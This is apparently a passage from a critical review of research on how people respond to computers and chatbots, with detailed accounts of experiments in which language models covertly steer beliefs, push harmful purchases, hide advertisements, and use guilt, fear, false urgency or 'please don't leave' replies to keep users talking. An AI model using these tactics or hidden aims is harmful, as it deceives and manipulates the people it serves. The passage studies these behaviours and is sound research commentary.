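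The banking chatbot called Alex seems to contradict this, because people agreed to its questionnaire more often than to the plain chatbot's. But Alex was asking for a favour, and a feeling of human contact gives people a reason to do one. People entering a card number care more about who might misuse it. If this explanation is right, the same chatbot should do better with humanlike wording when it asks for help and with plain wording when it asks for private data. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning both the wording and the type of request.

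The heuristic can involve some thought. People can reasonably expect that a booking program will not copy a card number for its own use. The mistake is to extend that confidence to the company that stores the number, since its employees could misuse it and outsiders could steal it.

### "How" messages and "why" messages

Kim and Duhachek (2020) also proposed that people respond to machines according to what they think machines are. They drew on construal-level theory, which distinguishes concrete thinking about how to do something from abstract thinking about why to do it. People generally assume that an artificial agent, unlike a person, has no goals or intentions, so they think about how it carries out its task. Kim and Duhachek predicted that people would find "how" messages from such an agent more fitting than "why" messages, and would comply with them more readily.

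Their experiments, with 1,668 people in total, supported this prediction. The difference also depended on whether the agent could learn from its surroundings independently. An agent that learns doesn't match most people's idea of a machine, so they have less reason to prefer "how" messages from it. This result strengthens the explanation, because an unrelated preference for practical advice would probably not change with the agent's ability to learn.

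This finding also conflicts with the simplest version of the social script theory. If people applied human scripts to a machine without considering what it was, its lack of goals would not affect which messages they accepted. For Nadia, the finding suggests that "Tap Allow, then choose the people you want to invite" would work better than a statement about why staying in touch with friends matters.

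Kim and Duhachek published their work before chatbots were widely used. Many people now use systems that discuss values fluently and remember past conversations, and some may no longer think of these systems as tools without goals. By Kim and Duhachek's reasoning, the advantage of "how" messages should shrink for those people.

### Empty and deceptive explanations

Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested Langer's placebic reasons in software that recommends meals. They divided 30 people into three groups. The prototype gave one group no explanation for its recommendations, another an empty explanation, and the third a real one. The empty explanation seemed to produce about as much trust as the real one.

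Eiband and colleagues had only about ten people in each group, so they could have detected only a huge difference between empty and real explanations. Their result is consistent with people ignoring an explanation's content, but also with a real explanation earning considerably more trust. They also measured trust rather than compliance, so their result is less relevant to what people do than Liang and colleagues' finding that a computer's empty reason works mainly when people lack the motivation to examine a request.

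A deceptive explanation has content, but it is misleading. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested such explanations in an online experiment with 1,192 people. About half judged news headlines, and the rest judged trivia. Participants rated how true each of 20 statements was, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the reasons, and the researchers selected the most coherent ones.

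| Change in belief, on the five-point scale | False headline labelled true | True headline labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label alone caused most of the harm, and adding an explanation increased its effect by a little less than half. Labels without explanations had more effect on people who trusted the AI system, as we would expect if they were deferring to its authority, but trust did not significantly increase the additional effect of an explanation. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection (the ability to resist the first answer that comes to mind) were not detectably better protected. People who thought they knew a lot about a headline's topic believed false headlines somewhat more when a deceptive explanation came with them.

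Danry and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. An invalid explanation may contain a true or believable fact that does not prove the verdict. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (a coefficient of −0.35). One sentence in the paper calls this an increase in belief, but the negative coefficient, the heading above the sentence and the discussion all indicate a decrease. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

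The validity of the explanations mattered, which counts against the idea that people respond only to an explanation's form, just as Folkes's results counted against the idea that any "because" is enough. But the finding is fragile, because the experiment used only 28 headlines. That leaves about seven valid and seven invalid deceptive explanations for the false headlines, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how believable their headlines were to begin with. The analysis also treated each person's 20 ratings as if they came from 20 different people, which usually makes results look more certain than they are.

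Another problem with the claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, is that Danry and colleagues measured how far people moved their ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. Since people often start out roughly right, the deceptive explanations had more room to shift their ratings. The preregistered plan also did not include this comparison between deceptive and honest explanations.

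They also seem to have mislabelled at least one trivia item. In a printed example, they label "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the reply that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

The main finding, that people find a false verdict more convincing when it comes with a reason, does not depend on that item, but it does not show that they stopped thinking. Participants who read that an organisation had announced a bus tour could not check this, and in ordinary life such a specific detail is some evidence that a claim is true, so even a careful reader might have changed her mind. Deceptive explanations can work on people who are thinking, which makes them a different danger from explanations that give no real reason.

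### Failures to replicate

Reeves and Nass wrote that the tendency to treat media like real life "applies to everyone", whatever their age or knowledge. They argued that human brains never evolved an automatic way to tell machines from people, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was alive and usually a person. If they are right, a few decades of practice with computers should make no difference.

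Heyselaar tested this in 2022 by repeating the politeness experiment, with the original scripts and procedure, on 132 people from the participant pool of Radboud University in the Netherlands. This time participants gave the tutor an average rating of 5.7 out of 10 whether they answered on its own computer or on the one next door. The original difference, which came from only 20 students, was about 1.6 standard deviations, implausibly large for a subtle social courtesy. Given the replication, a difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely.

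Heyselaar concluded that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors. But both of her groups gave ratings as high as those of the original group that had supposedly been polite. She acknowledges that people used to the cloud may have assumed that the two computers shared their answers, so they could have been polite to both. People at a Dutch university may also not have cared how well a computer taught them facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. These possibilities leave some room for the original theory, but they don't make the 1994 result more reliable.

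Heyselaar suggests that the effect depends on the technology being new. The students of the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised was new to them. She notes that children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but not after three weeks, and that people who talked to a chatbot for three weeks felt less close to it over time. She also sorts later studies by whether the technology was new. A talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016 produced social responses, while a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 did not.

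The sorting is not very convincing, because she did it after the results were known. Few people had talked to a chatbot in 2003, so it could easily have gone in the other group. Lombard and Xu mention a 2004 experiment in which people with more experience of computers responded more warmly to a computer's flattery, which is also evidence against the novelty explanation.

*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that people aged 18 to 29 no longer respond socially to computers, whereas those aged 43 to 51 still do. This contradicts the claim that the effect applies to everyone. The preprint attributes the difference to familiarity. Gerritsen and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation when people in their study did no extra favours for a computer that had helped them. But the older group may well have used desktop computers for longer than the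 younger group. If familiarity weakens the effect, the older group should have lost it first, unless the effect depends on whether people grew up with computers that talk.

*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another proposal, that people who spend a lot of time with media gradually learn "human-media" scripts and follow these mindlessly instead of the scripts they use with other people. For example, someone who has seen thousands of permission boxes may tap Allow out of habit, though they would never agree to a person's request that way. If the proposal is right, a study that failed to find politeness towards a computer would not show that people had started to think about computers' requests.

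Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people used more social expressions towards an interviewer labelled as human than towards one labelled as a computer. People can therefore respond socially to a machine, but less strongly than they would to a person.

The evidence is thinner for language models. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) argue that chatbots are still new enough and rich enough in social cues for the theory to apply. They showed 327 students in German-speaking countries recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a chatbot tells a student, Hannah, that the cafeteria will be open for another half hour. She finds the doors locked and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria."

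The chatbot has no information about the doors, and the voice reads the sentence neutrally. Participants still expected the chatbot to recognise the sarcasm and respond to it, for instance with an apology. About two-thirds of them reported extensive or very extensive experience with chatbots, so the mistake is not limited to newcomers.

People make the same mistake with each other, because they find it hard to set aside what they know and the listener doesn't. The experiment shows that they also make it with a chatbot, but there was no human listener for comparison and nobody was asked to grant a request. Expecting a chatbot to understand a remark is also different from feeling obliged to be polite to it.

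### Observations that would show an unthinking response

As in the photocopier experiment, the best sign of an unthinking response would be that people agreed as often when given an empty reason as when given a good one, and more often than when given none. Detecting a difference would require far larger groups than those in Eiband and colleagues' study.

A second test is to distract people while they use a machine. Reeves and Nass held that people automatically accept what seems real. If so, someone who has to keep an eight-digit number in mind while answering a chatbot should respond more socially than someone with nothing else to do. Lee's flattery study fits this prediction, because analytical people were less susceptible than intuitive ones. But it compared different kinds of people, and an experiment that assigned the distraction at random would give much stronger evidence.

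People's later accounts of their own behavior are the weakest evidence. Nass and Moon treated people's denial that they had responded socially to a machine as a sign of mindlessness, but people would also deny it if they hadn't responded that way, or if they had and felt silly about it. A fast answer is also ambiguous, because someone who decided years ago how to handle permission boxes can apply that decision in a second. Laughter at a robot's greeting is stronger evidence, because people rarely laugh at something they haven't noticed.

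Another test would be to interrupt people after they answer a request. A chatbot could ask a thousand users for their contacts, giving a real reason, an empty one or none, while half of the users are distracted. A random half of each group would then have to type what the contacts are for before their answer takes effect. People who had already weighed the request should mostly keep their answer. If the empty reason raised agreement mainly among the distracted users, and many of them changed their minds when they tried to type what the contacts were for, that would be good evidence that they first agreed without thinking.

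## Experiments in which language models try to change beliefs and choices

The computers and robots in the earlier experiments could do little more than make a request. A language model can also argue, answer objections and supply real or invented facts on almost any subject. If people change their minds after talking to one, they may have responded to manipulative cues or to the information it gave them.

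To get Nadia to share her contacts, for example, her chatbot could remind her how bad she felt when she forgot her sister's birthday. It could also tell her, in a businesslike tone, that people who share their contacts miss half as many appointments, a figure it made up. A check for guilt trips would catch the reminder but not the made-up figure.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person considered a question about public policy, finance or health, marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the question, and then marked their view again. Chance decided how they learned about it:

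- Cards: people turned over six cards with fixed text, which together favoured one side.
- Covert goal only: people exchanged at least five messages with a chatbot whose hidden task was to move them towards one side. Its instructions did not tell it to use manipulative cues, and they forbade it to invent information or deceive.
- Covert goal and cues: people talked to a chatbot that had a hidden task of the same kind and instructions to use manipulative cues.

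The team chose eight cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. In the invented examples below, a chatbot argues for live facial recognition by the police, one of the policies in the British and American experiments.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "If you oppose this and a child goes missing, could you live with yourself?" |
| Appeal to fear, by exaggerating or inventing a danger | "Without it, no street in your town will be safe." |
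| Othering and maligning | "The only people who object are criminals and their friends." |
| Doubt about one's environment | "You can't believe anything the newspapers print about this." |
| Doubt about one's own perception | "I don't think you understood what you saw on the news." |
| False promise | "Support this and nobody will ever break into your house." |
| Pressure to conform | "Everyone else in your area has already come round." |
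| False urgency or scarcity | "You have to decide today." |

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started. People who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who started on the same side, or at the midpoint, counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

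Participants could also act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their chosen division. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects, and could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

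### Results by domain

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, among people who started out preferring the other fund, 327 switched after talking to the chatbot told to use cues and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327 ÷ 175, or 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.4, where 1 would mean no difference. The shares who switched were 65 and 35 per cent, so people who talked to the chatbot were a little less than twice as likely to switch, even though the odds ratio is above 3.

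The percentages in the table were calculated from the paper's counts. The rows for changing sides include only people who began on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal only | Chatbot also told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
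| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, both chatbots changed significantly more beliefs than the cards did. They also led more people to sign petitions and, in finance, to stake money. The difference in donations was not significant for either chatbot alone, although combining the two gives a p-value of about 0.03. In health, only the chatbot told to use cues changed more people's minds than the cards did, and neither chatbot had a detectable effect on spending.

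Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But an odds ratio depends on the comparison group as well as the chatbot, and the health cards were unusually persuasive. Among people who already leaned towards the view the cards supported, the health cards strengthened the beliefs of 58 per cent and the finance cards 17 per cent. The chatbot told to use cues strengthened the beliefs of 59 per cent in health and 49 per cent in finance, so by that measure it did better in health. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the pattern, and suggest that people found the health cards appealing because they looked like reviews from other users.

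The experiments with people also did not include a chatbot without a hidden goal for comparison. A chatbot answers questions and gives people longer to think about the subject than cards do, so even a neutral one might have made people more willing to change their minds or stake a dollar. The advantage over the cards therefore shows what a one-sided conversation can do, but not how much of the effect came from the hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because it covers honest persuasion as well as manipulation.

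It also doesn't measure harm, because some people talked to a chatbot that favoured the risky fund and others to one that favoured the steady fund, and either fund could be a reasonable choice. Many people did seem to misjudge the chatbot's purpose, though. In finance, the chatbot was trying to steer people, but they gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

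The country comparisons are harder to interpret. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, for instance, they were more willing to give up money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons combine people who talked to a chatbot with people who read cards. Participants in India may have been more willing to donate regardless of what they had read, so the results don't show that the chatbots influenced them more.

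### Whether more cues meant more influence

A second language model marked the cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the chatbot with only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common.

The chatbot that used the cues more than three times as often changed 49 per cent of opponents' minds, compared with 46 per cent for the goal-only chatbot, and the two obtained donations equally often. Using more cues may have a modest benefit, since the true difference in changed minds could be anywhere from about 3 points in favour of the goal-only chatbot to 10 points in favour of the other. But the goal-only chatbot achieved most of the improvement over the cards with far fewer cues, which suggests that the cues were not the main cause of that improvement.

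Health is the exception: 55 per cent of people changed sides after talking to the chatbot told to use cues, and 41 per cent after talking to the chatbot given only a goal. The cues may have helped, but Akbulut and colleagues did not count them in the health conversations. People also found the goal-only chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, which may be why it changed fewer minds. The ban on inventing information may also have held it back.

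In the policy experiments, people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so in conversations where it used maligning or raised doubt about their environment. These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, because a chatbot may appeal to guilt in response to someone who keeps disagreeing. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

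The cue counts are uncertain. The model that marked the cues was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker, so the connection between cues and success could be stronger than it appears. Still, cue frequency did not consistently predict success, which is good evidence against using cue counts to measure influence.

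### Chatbots that recommend the wrong option

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, included a chatbot that simply tried to help, the comparison missing from DeepMind's experiments. They asked 233 people to imagine themselves in three situations. Some people imagined making purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others imagined emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four choices, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but continuing fees.

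People rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One gave unbiased help. Another had a hidden aim of steering the person to a harmful option. It scored 100 points for one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others, and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

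| Change after the conversation | Neutral chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results. Its abstract gives slightly different ones for purchases, 35.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot and 62.3 per cent for the chatbot with only a hidden aim. Moving to a harmful option includes switching from one harmful option to another.

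The increases in harmful choices correspond to a Cohen's h of 0.64 to 0.68. Cohen's h measures the gap between two percentages, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The analysis treated each person's three decisions as independent, but the differences would remain significant even if each person had responded the same way in all three situations.

Few participants wrote that the chatbot seemed to be trying to influence them. After the purchases, 5 of the 38 people whose chatbot had only a hidden aim wrote this, as did 11 of the 38 whose chatbot also had tactics. For the emotional problems, the corresponding numbers were 3 of 37 and 4 of 41. Nobody had asked them directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so.

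The list of tactics therefore had no measurable additional effect on people's decisions, and it may have made the chatbot easier to catch. Sabour and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough, because the chatbot without the list was also told to work out the person's beliefs and emotions and to consider the vulnerabilities of their personality.

The tactics also show how much a count of cues depends on which cues are listed. Over 80 per cent of the replies from the chatbot with tactics used pleasant associations, diversion, justification or charm. For example, it might tell people how happy a product would make them or steer them away from its price. None of these four tactics clearly matches one of DeepMind's eight cues. Only 2 to 5 per cent of replies used guilt, and 3 per cent or less used urgency. DeepMind's count could therefore have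 given this chatbot a low score even though it led most shoppers to a harmful option.

Much of what the chatbot did resembled argument. Justification, for instance, meant presenting a high price as an investment in oneself. The products had no names or brands, so people couldn't look them up, and the chatbot was their only adviser. Nobody spent money, and the shopper's needs came from a script. People spending their own wages would probably check more, although a real shopper could also be in a hurry and have only one source of advice.

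The experiment provides little evidence about who is most susceptible. Sabour and colleagues tested about 25 personal characteristics in each domain, including personality, education and trust in AI. Only two results were statistically significant, self-esteem for the purchases and a measure of commitment to social norms for the emotional problems, which is no more than we would expect by chance.

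### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

A chatbot can also serve a hidden interest without arguing for anything. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built one that worked products and brands into its answers, as some companies had begun to do. They told 179 people in the United States that the study was about the chatbot's personality. The participants used it for tasks such as planning meals and writing stories. Some received no advertisements, some received unlabelled ones, and some received ones with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

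In the groups with advertisements, 67 to 88 per cent of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant was writing a story when the chatbot mentioned Marvel, and thought the mention was simply relevant. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Across all the groups, 35 per cent of people thought they could tell when a chatbot was advertising to them.

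Participants rated a chatbot with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than one without them. When the advertisements were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Of the roughly 120 people who received advertisements, 27 asked the chatbot about a product it had promoted.

Nobody had to buy anything, so these results concern attention and opinions. The study had only about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising, so its comparisons between groups are imprecise. Even so, the reaction to the label suggests that when people know who benefits from a recommendation, they take it into account. Without the label, they could think sensibly about an answer and still be misled, because they assumed an assistant would name a product only for their benefit. Once Tang and colleagues explained what the chatbot had been doing, many participants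 called the practice manipulative, although the chatbot had used no guilt, fear or urgency.

### Open argument and the number of claims

Other researchers have studied how persuasive chatbots are when they argue openly for a position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and others, 2025) examined what makes political chatbots persuasive. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the amount of factual information in the replies mattered more than the model's size or how closely it tailored its messages to the individual.

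The team assigned the chatbots' instructions at random, then compared the average number of claims each set of instructions produced with people's attitudes afterwards. Because of the random assignment, the people who received more claims were not simply more open to persuasion from the start. The design cannot completely isolate the effect of the claims, because instructions to give more facts may also change the length and tone of the replies.

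*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. The four experiments included 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The chatbots were instructed to persuade by providing information. The table shows how far people moved towards the persuader's side on average, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

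| Persuader | Movement |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reasons to try hard. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

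The AI's most obvious advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, but the groups also differed in other ways. The limits on the AI changed the length and speed of its responses as well as the number of claims, so it is unclear which of the three mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

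The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or fitted them more closely to what the other person had said.

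### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with an AI, some chatted with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and others had a chat about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

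Donating is better evidence about behaviour than a rating on a scale, although giving up part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. In a questionnaire afterwards, people rated the AI above the canvassers on every tactic listed, including emotional appeals and building up from small commitments. People who had just given money may have rated everything about the conversation more highly, so we can't tell from their answers which tactic worked.

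Facts may also be less effective at prompting other kinds of action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, and in which changes in attitude did not necessarily come with changes in behaviour.

Most of the influence faded. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. When the researchers offered the donation group another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much participants gave. One conversation can be enough for a fraudster who needs a payment that day, but a lasting change in someone's politics would probably take repeated contact.

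### Many claims as argument or as a cue

A large number of claims could persuade people in two ways. People might read the claims and find some convincing. Or, without weighing any particular claim, they might treat the number of claims as a heuristic cue that the other side knows the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues write that their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

The accuracy results seem at first to favour the cue explanation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People also had little idea when a persuader was getting facts wrong. The proportion of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

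But this does not show that people stopped reasoning. Even a careful reader may believe a false claim that she cannot check, as with the deceptive explanations that Danry and colleagues tested.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Theories of heuristic processing predict a difference in this direction, but it could also arise because people who know less have more to learn from the facts.

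The follow-up offers weak evidence against the idea that people were mainly responding to volume. Psychologists generally expect attitudes formed with little thought to fade faster, and long, instant messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. If volume was the main cause, the AI's influence should therefore have faded faster than the humans'. Instead, the AI kept about 14 per cent of its original effect, compared with 5 per cent for the humans. Both remaining effects are too small and uncertain for the comparison to show much.

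The method that Conner and colleagues used for foot-in-the-door requests would be a better test. One chatbot could give 30 relevant claims, a second could give 30 true but largely irrelevant claims, and a third could give 5 of the strongest claims. If the irrelevant claims persuaded people as well as the 30 relevant ones, people would be responding to the number of claims. If the 5 strong claims did nearly as well as the 30 relevant ones, people would be responding mostly to content.

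For now, both processes seem likely to contribute. Neither looks much like Langer's mindlessness, because people read and replied for a median of 14 minutes. Also, when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's output, people's ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell the most. Those ratings could still reflect an impression of expertise rather than actual learning.

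False claims don't seem to make a persuader much less effective. The AI models in these experiments varied widely in accuracy, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less so. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a developer who cares only about persuasion has no reason to check them. A chatbot can then mislead people with many plausible errors, which a search for false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear would mostly miss.

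### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so researchers can instead have a second language model play the user. Akbulut and colleagues did this alongside their policy experiments to see how often Gemini used manipulative cues.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Replies with cues, real people | Replies with cues, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
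| Covert goal and manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the user decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The chatbots' instructions ranked in the same order in the simulated conversations as in those with real people. The simulations also included the only test of the model without a persuasive goal. The rate in that test was 1.9 per cent, which suggests that the model rarely used these cues unless it was trying to persuade. But the other simulated rates were more than twice as high as those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They could also make the chatbot more aggressive when no real person would see its replies, which may explain part of the gap.

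Simulated users are even less suitable for measuring whether manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues told some simulated users that they tended to accept the assistant's advice and others that they tended to resist it. Counting how many gave in would largely measure the effect of those instructions. Even without such instructions, the result would depend on how one language model predicts that people respond to another.

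Sabour and colleagues object that simulated conversations leave out the changing beliefs, emotions and perceived consequences that make real people more or less susceptible. For example, a model playing a shopper has no real budget, and a model playing someone who forgot her sister's birthday has no real relationship to damage.

Language models can also rate answers differently from how people do. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to a standard set of tasks, it scored the advertising chatbot lower than the ordinary one in every category. But human participants, who worked on different tasks, rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more helpful and credible than the one without. A company that relied only on GPT-4o's grades might have concluded that users would dislike the advertisements.

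## Observation of deployed AI systems

In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and usually wrote its instructions. Outside the laboratory, companies decide how their systems behave, and people use them for their own purposes. Records of this use can show what ordinary people encounter, but they rarely include a comparison group, so causes are harder to establish.

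An observation can show an attempt, an effect or a harm. If Nadia says goodnight and her chatbot answers "Don't go yet", that is an attempt to influence her. If she stays ten minutes longer than she otherwise would have, the message has had an effect. If she then oversleeps and misses her train, she has suffered a harm. Attempts are the easiest to observe, because they appear in the text the system writes.

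### Replies to people who say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps write when a user tries to leave.

To check whether people say goodbye to chatbots, they first searched three collections of real conversations for 60 farewell expressions. These appeared in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those in each of the other two collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A goodbye therefore gives an app a recognisable moment to intervene, though only in a minority of conversations.

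In the audit, the team tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot. The team then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, with a new account or conversation each time. The paper's abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells", although the user was simulated and the goodbyes were scripted.

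The team judged 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz to be emotionally manipulative, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's main figure of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps is 31 per cent.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Example |
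|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." |
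| Physical or coercive restraint, in words | 13% | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | The chatbot carries on with the conversation |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used several tactics.

Two members of the team classified the replies and agreed almost every time, which shows that they applied their categories consistently. Other people might still disagree about which replies are manipulative. A friend could say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. Even without that category, 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative, and replies like "Please don't leave, I need you!" are harder to interpret as innocent.

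The audit is good evidence that several popular apps try to keep people from leaving, even after only a few messages. It is weaker evidence of why they do so. On three of the apps, the team talked to popular characters chosen at random, and a character written as a jealous lover might grab someone's arm because that fits the role. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions or from the way the models were trained. The rates for real users may also differ, since Google DeepMind's model used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated users as with real ones. Because no person received these replies, the audit can't show whether they affect or harm people.

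### Whether the replies keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues ran separate experiments with their own chatbot to measure effects. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The program then prompted them to send a goodbye and gave them a randomly chosen reply. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

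| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "One more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat significantly longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective reply added 82 seconds. The paper's claim that such replies increase engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. That ratio is so large because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost none.

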